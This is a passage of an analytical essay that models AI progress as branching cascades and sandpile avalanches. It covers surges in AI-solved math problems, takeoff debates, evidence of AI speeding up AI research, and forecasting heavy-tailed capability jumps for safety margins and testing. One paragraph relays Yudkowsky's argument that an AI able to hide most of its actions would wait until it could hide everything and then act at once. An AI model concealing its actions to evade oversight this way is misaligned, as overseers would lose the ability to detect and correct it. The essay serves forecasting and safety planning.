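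Counting solved problems avoids some of the trouble with scales. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a full year was four.

This looks like an avalanche, but steady progress could also produce it if many problems are about equally hard. Suppose the difficulties of 100 problems follow a bell curve, and AI solves every problem below its current ability. Ability starts 3.4 below the average difficulty and rises by 1.5 every six months, both measured in standard deviations.

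| Six-month period | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability at the end, relative to the average problem | −1.9 | −0.4 | +1.1 | +2.6 |
| Problems solved during the period | 3 | 32 | 52 | 13 |

In this example, ability never grows faster over time, and solving one problem doesn't help solve any other. The starting point and speed were chosen to reproduce djbinder's 32, so the match isn't evidence that real difficulties are distributed this way. But the example does show that a jump from 3 solutions to 32 can happen without a cascade or faster AI research.

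Grace found the same pattern in transatlantic travel. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually after 1903, but they could not compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When they managed it in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liners, so many years of steady improvement appeared in the record for crossing speed at once. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, and Grace thinks someone who tracked the speed of rockets could have predicted it.

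One large release of mathematical results fits this account well. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI gave a single model about 4,000 open problems and in October published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The results cover most broad areas of mathematics and took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each. Only 21% were counterexamples, so a sudden improvement at finding counterexamples can't explain why so many results came at once. A better explanation is that the model's general ability had reached the level needed for many problems at the same time.

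Some results also seem to depend on others. Leech and colleagues report that the model's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions, relies on two other new results in the release. Four other papers in the release cite the model's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected to how prime numbers are spaced. About six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis with the company's internal models. If his proof needed the partial result, the two would be linked as steps in a cascade. Otherwise, two laboratories may have reached the required level of capability at about the same time.

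Researchers could measure this dependence directly by counting, for each of the 372 results, how many others need it in their proofs. The average would give a rough branching ratio for the release. Counting citations alone would overstate the ratio, because a proof may not need every result its paper cites. A better experiment would be to give the same 4,000 problems to a series of older and newer models, each working on one problem at a time without access to any of the new results. If the number of solutions still surged from one model to the next, the problems must be close together in difficulty; otherwise, earlier solutions must have been making later ones possible.

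## Feedback in automated AI research

A better AI model can speed up the work on every later model, whereas a solved problem in mathematics may help with a few others. If we count AI progress in advances of some standard size, the branching ratio k is the average number of further advances that one advance directly leads to. If k is below 1, every cascade of advances eventually ends.

### How large the cascades get

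One advance leads on average to k others, those lead to k² more, and so on. When k is below 1, the average size of the whole cascade, counting the first advance, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

If M is the sum, the terms after the first add up to kM, so M = 1 + kM, which gives M = 1/(1 − k). The average cascade therefore has 2 advances when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99.

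Individual cascades vary enormously around this average. Suppose the number of advances that each one directly leads to follows a Poisson distribution with mean k. The chance that a cascade contains exactly s advances is then

P(s) = e^(−ks) × (ks)^(s−1) / s!

With k at 0.9, about 41% of cascades end after the first advance, although the mean is 10. For large s, a standard approximation for s! gives

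P(s) ≈ [1/(k√(2π))] × s^(−3/2) × e^(−s/s_c), where 1/s_c = k − 1 − ln k

The factor s^(−3/2) is a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, the standard value for avalanches. The last factor cuts this off around s_c, which is close to 2/(1 − k)² when k is near 1. Bringing k ten times closer to 1, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the average cascade ten times larger and raises the cutoff a hundredfold, from about 200 to about 20,000. At k = 1 there is no cutoff, and about 8% of cascades exceed 100 advances and 0.8% exceed 10,000.

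Above 1 the average is infinite, but many cascades still die out by chance. A cascade never stops only if at least one of the first advance's direct successors starts a cascade that never stops. The probability p of this satisfies

p = 1 − e^(−kp)

For k = 1.1, the solution is about 0.18, so about 18% of cascades never stop. The figure is 2% for k = 1.01 and 80% for k = 2.

The speed of a runaway cascade depends on both the branching ratio k and the length of a generation, which is the time between an advance and those it directly leads to. At k = 1.1, the number of advances in the cascade doubles about every seven generations. That is about seven weeks if a generation lasts a week, and nearly two years if it lasts three months.

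### What could hold research near 1

A sandpile stays near its critical state because sand falls off the edges. In a chain reaction without such losses, k, the average number of further events each event triggers, rises past 1 and keeps rising. AI research would behave like a sandpile only if rapid progress lowered k and something else slowly raised it when progress was weak.

Harder problems are the best candidate for what lowers k after a burst of progress. Each advance uses up a relatively easy idea, so a burst could leave researchers with only difficult ones. New hardware or a new type of model might later open up fresh ideas and raise k again. But an advance also improves the AI systems that do the research, which raises k at the same time. Sandpiles have nothing comparable, since an avalanche never leaves the pile with more grains than before. The drive isn't slow either, because laboratories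 keep hiring people and buying computers while earlier advances are still taking effect.

Limited computing power would cap how much automation could speed up AI research. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments to run, AI that does everything else instantly can only double their pace. As a laboratory approached that limit, feedback would weaken, and progress would depend mostly on how quickly the laboratory got more computers. There is no obvious reason for such a steady constraint to produce cascades of all sizes.

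Slow experiments lengthen each generation without changing k. For example, a three-month training run delays the next advance but doesn't end the cascade.

People could also hold k down deliberately, as the operators of a nuclear reactor use neutron-absorbing rods to keep its chain reaction steady. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to slow the improvement of its models. An agreement to do so would be tuning from outside, not self-organization.

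None of these mechanisms clearly returns k to 1 from both above and below. Automation, meanwhile, tends to keep raising k. If human output stays the same, doubling the AI's output raises total research output by 50% when AI does half the labour, and nearly doubles it when AI does almost all of the labour.

### The nuclear pile and continuous takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both study the risks of advanced AI, have long disagreed about how suddenly such a process would take off. In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky brought up the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction, at the University of Chicago. An almost critical pile had existed only an hour earlier. He argued that people can always find a precursor that differs only slightly from the final system, but that this is little evidence that its effects were only slightly smaller. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least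 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. The Go program AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in Go-playing ability.

Yudkowsky was responding to Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is excellent at it, and expects people to use the mediocre version widely. Growth would then be very fast but continuous. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly ended the world.

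Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors implies for AI. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting for influence over the world, so a sudden gain in influence is unsurprising, whereas companies invest directly in making AI useful and should see smoother gains. Yudkowsky replies that human evolution is still evidence of what is possible, because a modest change in design produced ability in many areas at once.

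The branching model gives each of them some support. Yudkowsky is right that a tiny change in k can separate a process that always dies out from one that may not. But crossing 1 does not itself produce a jump, because at k = 1.01 only 2% of cascades run away, and those take about 70 generations to double. That can still be quick in a nuclear pile, where a generation of neutrons lasts a small fraction of a second, but a generation of AI research that includes training a new model takes weeks or months. A sudden takeoff would require k to rise well above 1 in a short time, or generations to become much shorter.

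Yudkowsky also has an argument that doesn't depend on k. An AI system that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything, and may then act at once. Gradual progress in concealment could therefore cause an abrupt change in behaviour, even without a cascade of advances.

Continuous growth can still leave little time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. That timetable leaves little room for the four-year doubling of world output in the 2018 essay. Growth is also fast and continuous in a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts superintelligence in about a year if a "software-only singularity" occurs, meaning that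 better software alone can keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of computers.

### Returns to software research

Economic models of research give a condition for that to happen. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the amount of research labour. A common form is

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c includes the available computing power. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as software improves. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much of it. E then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

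The ratio λ/β corresponds to k if each doubling of software efficiency counts as one advance. Doubling the labour speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ. If labour then stays at the new level, progress returns to its old pace after λ/β further doublings of A. When the ratio exceeds 1, each doubling therefore leads to more than one further doubling. The correspondence is closest when the ratio is near 1. Below 1, a branching cascade stops, whereas software in the economic model keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

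*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a version by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power used for research. With compute fixed, λ is 0.55. If β were 0.4, k would be about 1.4, and each doubling of software efficiency would make progress 11% faster. If β were 0.7, k would be about 0.8, and each doubling would make progress 10% slower. But if laboratories doubled their compute along with their labour, λ would effectively be 1, and progress could accelerate even with a β of 0.7.

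So two laboratories with identical software could be on opposite sides of the threshold because one can buy more computers. The exponent β is also hard to measure, because improvements get harder to find while laboratories add researchers and compute.

### Evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from a single company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts how METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The review's main public measure is AECI, an Anthropic index that combines scores on many tests, most of which have clear goals and checkable answers. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's models were gaining about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since then,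 which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but the internal models don't fit that description.

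METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and that other factors mattered more at the start, in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against the idea that something is holding research near k = 1, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

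Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high an estimate of AI's share. If AI makes researchers more productive, a laboratory has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below 50%. The two estimates differ partly because they divide the credit differently. If Anthropic buys the compute because AI has made it more valuable, the purchase is part of the feedback, though a weaker part because it depends on money and the supply of chips.

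Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline pace. On November 10, in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the basis for this as "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", so the statement is partly a forecast. On November 9, Anthropic had reported that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not itself seem to meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

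The filing also admits that Anthropic has in the past recognized a significant acceleration only after it had happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in mid-July. Zinner adds that the private version of that risk report implied a speed-up of 1.97, just short of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

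The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts mainly because of METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI is progressing at 1.7 times its historical pace. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% in even their most aggressive model. They now all expect that an AI system will be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

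If the kind of system they forecast arrives in 2027, that alone will not show that k is above 1, because one of their methods puts the date in July or September 2027 by extending the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration. Their full model, which includes feedback, gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure. Part of the gap between the two methods' dates comes from a higher estimate of current ability.

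### Why a speed-up is not a branching ratio

A speed-up compares the pace of research with what it would otherwise be. The branching ratio is about what each new advance adds. Suppose people alone make one advance per generation, and every advance leads to k more in the next generation. The pace, as a multiple of the human pace, then develops as follows:

| Generations of feedback | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 |
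|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 18.5 |
| Eventually | 2 | 10 | No limit |

A measured speed-up of 1.9 fits all three columns, since it could be nearly the final pace of a process with k = 0.5 or the first-generation pace of one that will run away. METR's confidence interval is far too wide to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. Even continued acceleration would not show that k is above 1, because at k = 0.9 the pace is still rising after ten generations. Anthropic's threshold requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring greater acceleration, which a process with k below 1 can satisfy for a while.

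The word "speed-up" also covers different quantities. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from training compute as well as software, so software would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments contribute equally to software progress, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps 10 because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. A laboratory could therefore truthfully report a speed-up of 2 in overall progress or 10 in labour for the same research, and neither number would be k.

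An experiment could estimate k more closely. A laboratory could give a new model to some research teams, leave similar teams with the old one, and compare their progress. Suppose the new model is one standard advance better than the old, and that over its useful life the teams with it make 1.3 advances while the others make 0.9. The difference of 0.4 would be an estimate of k at that level of ability. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether k was rising. Lifland and colleagues attempt something similar with existing data. They estimate how much each extra point on a capability index adds to the speed-up, and conclude that this effect must have been growing.

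A record of past cascades would be a poor substitute. If the number of successors is Poisson-distributed with mean k, the cascades that stop by themselves at k = 1.1 have the same size distribution as those at k = 0.906. The two cases differ only in that 18% of cascades at k = 1.1 never stop, and a record of five cascades has a 38% chance of including none of these. A runaway cascade also looks like an ordinary large one in its early generations.

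Even a precise estimate of k, from a long record in which k stayed below 1, would apply only to the conditions that produced the record. It would not show how k changes once AI does most of the research. Small cascades also would not show where a runaway cascade would end, because they stop long before they use up the available chips, electricity or good ideas.

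## What can be forecast when jumps are heavy-tailed

If the first three premises are true, AI drives itself to a critical state, its abrupt changes are avalanches, and their sizes follow a power law. The power law would then help a forecaster estimate how often large jumps will happen, but not when the next one will come. Similarly, an insurer who knows that a river floods badly about once in 50 years can set a premium but can't predict the week of the next flood. Predicting the next jump requires some measurement of the system's present state.

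### Predicting the next avalanche

Some researchers think no such measurement can help much, because in a critical state any small event might grow into a large one. *Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems* (Ramos, Altshuler and Måløy, 2008) cites a 1997 article on earthquakes by Robert Geller and three co-authors as an example of this view, along with a 1999 *Nature* debate.

The nine-site sandpile is a simple counterexample. When every site holds three grains, the next grain causes a large avalanche wherever it lands, but when the four sites beside the centre hold only two, it cannot cause one.

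Ramos and colleagues tested a real pile by dropping more than 55,000 steel beads, one at a time, between two glass plates and photographing the pile after each drop. The number of beads that moved followed a power law with an exponent of 1.6 over almost three orders of magnitude. Avalanches of more than 100 beads occurred about once every 26 drops. The waits between them were exponentially distributed, as they are for independent events, so the record of past avalanches was almost useless for predicting when the next one would occur.

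The photographs were more useful because they showed that the packing of the beads typically became more disordered over the 50 drops before a large avalanche. The team set an alarm to sound whenever disorder was higher than it had been 50 drops earlier. The alarm was on 51% of the time and caught 62% of the large avalanches. Large avalanches were therefore about 1.6 times as frequent with the alarm on as with it off, which is a real effect but a weak warning. Ramos and colleagues conclude that certain conditions must develop in the pile before a large avalanche can occur, and they note that this is consistent with Olson and Allen's work on earthquakes.

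Some simulated sandpiles are much more predictable than others. *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles* (Shah, 2025) reviews earlier studies of the Manna sandpile, in which toppling sites send grains to randomly chosen neighbours. Researchers could predict its large avalanches fairly well from the share of sites close to toppling, even in very large piles. The same approach did not seem to work on the original sandpile of Bak and colleagues.

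Shah studied a third model, in which grains only move downward. A large avalanche empties its path, so another is unlikely to follow the same path soon. An alarm that switches off for a while after each large avalanche therefore outperforms a random alarm, but this advantage persists in piles of any size only if the alarm covers one narrow strip. When Shah applied it to the whole pile, the gain was about one percentage point, because avalanches in distant places are unrelated. By analogy, pooling jumps across laboratories and abilities could hide any pattern that exists in one of them.

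The best result is in *Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile* (Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and Fronczak, 2026). In the Manna sandpile, the number of grains per site predicts extreme avalanches with an AUC of about 0.96, meaning that a pile about to have an extreme avalanche is denser than one that isn't about 96% of the time. The paper also finds that, among piles with exactly the same number of grains, the arrangement of the grains relative to the edges helps predict extreme avalanches.

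A forecast with an AUC of 0.96 can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one grain in 1,000 sets off an extreme avalanche, and that densities before extreme avalanches and at other times follow two bell curves of equal width. An alarm that catches 88% of the extreme avalanches would also sound before 10% of the other grains, so an extreme avalanche would follow fewer than one alarm in 100.

Nobody has found an equivalent of grain density in AI research. Within a training run, the best early warnings of induction came from measuring a known component inside the network, which, like grain density, is part of the system's state.

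### When slow recovery is a warning

Another kind of warning applies to a system that is moving toward a transition. Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought the idea to wide attention in 2009. Let x be the system's distance from its usual state, measured at regular steps:

x_next = (1 − κ)x + noise

The recovery rate κ is the fraction of a disturbance that disappears at each step. In many transitions, κ falls to zero as the usual state becomes unstable. A disturbance halves in one step when κ is 0.5, but takes about 14 steps to halve when κ is 0.05. If the noise stays the same, this drop in κ makes the variance of x nearly eight times as large and raises the correlation between successive readings from 0.5 to 0.95. An observer could therefore notice that a transition is approaching without knowing its cause.

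The method needs a long record and a system that approaches the transition slowly. It can fail if a large shock pushes the system across the transition before κ has fallen much, which is a particular risk in first-order transitions, where a second stable state already exists. It also suits self-organized criticality poorly, because slow recovery is a useful warning only in a system that is usually far from the transition. A sandpile stays near its critical state, so it always recovers slowly, whether the next avalanche is small or large.

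In AI, the most promising place to measure recovery times is a training run, where researchers could slightly perturb copies of the network's weights at intervals. Recovery is hard to define for the record of released models because that record has no steady state to return to.

### Events with their own mechanism

The physicist Didier Sornette argues that in many systems the largest events, which he calls dragon-kings, do not belong to the same power law as the rest. The first part of *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* explains that they come from mechanisms, such as positive feedback, that operate only under certain conditions. A forecaster who fits a power law to the ordinary events would therefore underestimate the largest ones. The sandpile with a first-order transition produces dragon-kings in the form of enormous, almost periodic avalanches that are distinct from the small ones. A jump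 caused by runaway feedback in AI research would be another example.

A dragon-king is hard to recognize after the event. If 30 events follow a power law with τ = 2.5, the chance that any exceeds 1,000 times the minimum is about 0.1%, so an event that large would suggest a separate mechanism. But with only 30 events, it is quite possible to estimate τ as 2.5 when it is actually 2, in which case the chance would be about 3%.

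The hopeful side of Sornette's view is that a separate mechanism may have its own precursors. His best-known model describes financial bubbles. If H is the logarithm of a price, then

H(t) = A + (t_c − t)^m × [B + D cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)]

where t_c is the date of the predicted change and the other six symbols are constants. If D is 0 and m is 1, this is ordinary exponential growth. If m is between 0 and 1 and B is negative, growth becomes ever faster as t_c approaches. The cosine adds fluctuations that come closer and closer together. Sornette typically finds an ω of 6 to 8 in financial data. At ω = 7, each cycle is about 2.5 times as short as the one before, so a cycle of two years would give way to one of ten months and then one of four.

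Runchey's essay proposes fitting this formula to the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The proposal is attractive because it could be proved wrong in several ways: m could fall outside the range, the fluctuations could be missing, or t_c could pass without any change. Runchey doesn't attempt the fit, because the record is too short to estimate seven constants. For m between 0 and 1, the formula gives H the finite value A at t_c, and only the growth rate becomes infinite. Runchey's reading of t_c as the date when the time horizon stops being finite is therefore incorrect.

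### How often large jumps would happen

If timing is out of reach, frequency may still be useful. The following example is invented, because no usable data set of real jumps exists. Suppose an average of 20 models appear each year, at random times. Each brings a jump in some ability, equal to at least one month of that ability's earlier trend. (The jumps are in many different abilities, so their sizes don't add up to a year's progress.) If sizes follow a power law with τ = 2.5, the exceedance formula puts the chance that a given jump is worth 12 months or more at

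q = 12^−1.5 ≈ 0.024

and the chance of at least one such jump in a year is 1 − e^(−20q), or about 38%. An exponential distribution with the same minimum and the same mean of three months gives 8%.

| Yearly chance of a jump of at least | τ = 2.2 | τ = 2.5 | τ = 2.8 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 90% | 74% | 55% | 81% |
| 12 months | 64% | 38% | 20% | 8% |
| 24 months | 36% | 16% | 6% | 0.02% |
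| 60 months | 14% | 4% | 1% | Practically zero |

At six months, the exponential gives a higher chance than the power law with τ = 2.5. Several quiet years with an occasional moderate jump would therefore be no reason to prefer the exponential, though the two distributions make very different predictions about what could come next.

The three power-law columns show how strongly the forecast depends on τ. With 30 past jumps, an estimate of 2.5 has a standard error of about 0.27, so 2.2 and 2.8 are both plausible values. The yearly chance of a 12-month jump is 64% if τ is 2.2 and 20% if it is 2.8, and a 95% interval for that chance would run from about 12% to 84%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 900 jumps, or 45 years of releases at this rate, and the process is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

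Uncertainty about τ also tends to raise the estimated chance of the largest jumps. If the three values of τ in the table are equally likely, the average chance of a 60-month jump is about 6%, compared with 4% at the middle value. The true chance could be much lower if there is an unknown cutoff, or higher if there is a dragon-king. The bottom rows depend almost entirely on the assumption that the power law continues beyond the observed jumps.

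In this example, a jump doesn't help predict when the next one will come. If five years pass without a jump of 12 months, the chance of one in the sixth year is still 38%. A forecaster who thinks a jump is "overdue", or that the danger has passed, is assuming a different model.

### Test intervals and safety margins

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to attack computer systems, and match their safeguards to the results. A safety margin is how much further an ability could rise before those safeguards became inadequate. Margins must be larger when jumps are heavy-tailed. With τ = 2.5, limiting the yearly chance of a jump beyond the margin to 5% requires a margin of about 53 months of trend, compared with about 13 under the exponential. Uncertainty in τ makes the margin hard to set, since the required margin is about 28 months at τ = 2.8 and 144 months at τ = 2.2.

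More frequent testing is a partial substitute. It limits how much gradual progress can build up between tests and how long a jump can go unnoticed. But it can't make jumps smaller, so if one jump takes an ability from well below the danger level to well above it, even daily tests would give no advance warning.

Test schedules tied to computation can leave long gaps at the end of a run. Suppose a developer tests a model each time its training computation quadruples, and the run uses computation at a constant rate for 100 days. If the final test comes on day 100, the previous one was on day 25. A jump on day 30 would go unnoticed for 70 days. A test before release would still protect the public, but staff or automated systems inside the company might already be using the model. Testing after every 10% increase in computation would shorten the last gap to about nine days.

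Outside observers have a longer delay because they usually see a model only after its developer does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams. It also proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These measures describe the state of the system instead of counting past jumps. They are therefore the right kind of data for judging whether conditions for a large jump are developing, though nobody has yet shown that they predict one.

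Safeguards also take time to build. If one takes six months, a developer that starts only after a test reveals the ability must either stop using the model during that time or run it without adequate protection. In the invented example, the chance of at least one 12-month jump in any six-month period is about 21%. It therefore makes sense to build safeguards for abilities well beyond the current ones and to decide beforehand what would trigger a halt. This advice depends only on the heavy tail, so it would hold even if the sandpile theory were wrong about AI.

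### Steady progress that becomes dangerous suddenly

Danger can also increase abruptly without any jump in ability. Suppose a model's chance of completing a certain attack rises steadily, tenfold each year, and attackers make 10,000 independent attempts a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
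| Chance of at least one success in the year | 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Chance that a test of 100 attempts finds a success | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The danger in a given year goes from unlikely to almost certain between years 2 and 4, although the model improves at a constant rate. The test would probably still find nothing in year 4. A developer could foresee the danger only by running far more attempts or measuring partial progress on each one.

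Attacks that require several abilities can have the same effect. If a model can write malicious code and find targets but can't avoid detection, improving at the first two changes little. Once it learns to avoid detection, all three become useful together, and the later this happens, the more time the other two have had to improve. Testing only for the complete attack would miss this build-up. In both cases the crossing is predictable in principle, but the forecaster has to know how the danger depends on the steadily rising quantity.

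### Perplexity as a smooth measure

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed whether log-perplexity could serve as a single smooth measure of AI progress. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability that a model gives to the token that comes next. It is the loss from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical p of 0.37, and 0.76 to 0.47.

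OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. He also published figures for OpenAI's own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks "a similar avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He uses "avalanche" figuratively, since his forecast doesn't depend on one advance triggering another.

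Pretraining loss has already failed to reflect one jump, because it does not include gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

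If those scores use the same scale as AECI, on which Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025, the difference between GPT-4o and o1 equals about a year of progress. The two models had nearly the same loss. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4, also had little advantage over it on this measure, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to later training and reasoning models.

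As in the quantization model, a falling average loss can hide jumps during pretraining. Suppose a new ability matters for one token in 100,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 5. The average then falls by only 0.00005. At OpenAI's pace before 2026, it would have fallen that much in less than a day. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that such sudden changes do occur on individual examples and often don't show up in aggregate curves. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, for a class of transformers, if a model predicts even one sequence accurately and confidently, it gets another sequence wrong despite very low perplexity.

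OpenAI's pretraining loss hasn't fallen smoothly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 of the company's models and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A line fitted to the earlier models would have badly underestimated the later improvement. Some of the acceleration could come from the measurement, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test data are limited. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact, but Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

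Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we would not know which abilities a model would have at a given loss. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the loss curve. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 could therefore be right about timing and still give little help in choosing safeguards.

A limit on pre-training loss could also cause a capability jump. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies would keep discovering better training methods, but the limit would stop them from using those methods fully. If a company broke the limit, or everyone agreed to lift it, the unused improvements could raise capabilities quickly.

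Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still gain ability about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models do (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading laboratories, and unused pretraining methods kept improving at the usual pace, a two-year limit would hold back about a year of progress, and lifting it could release that progress in a jump. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading laboratories. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from faster progress later, and because developers could lift the limit gradually.
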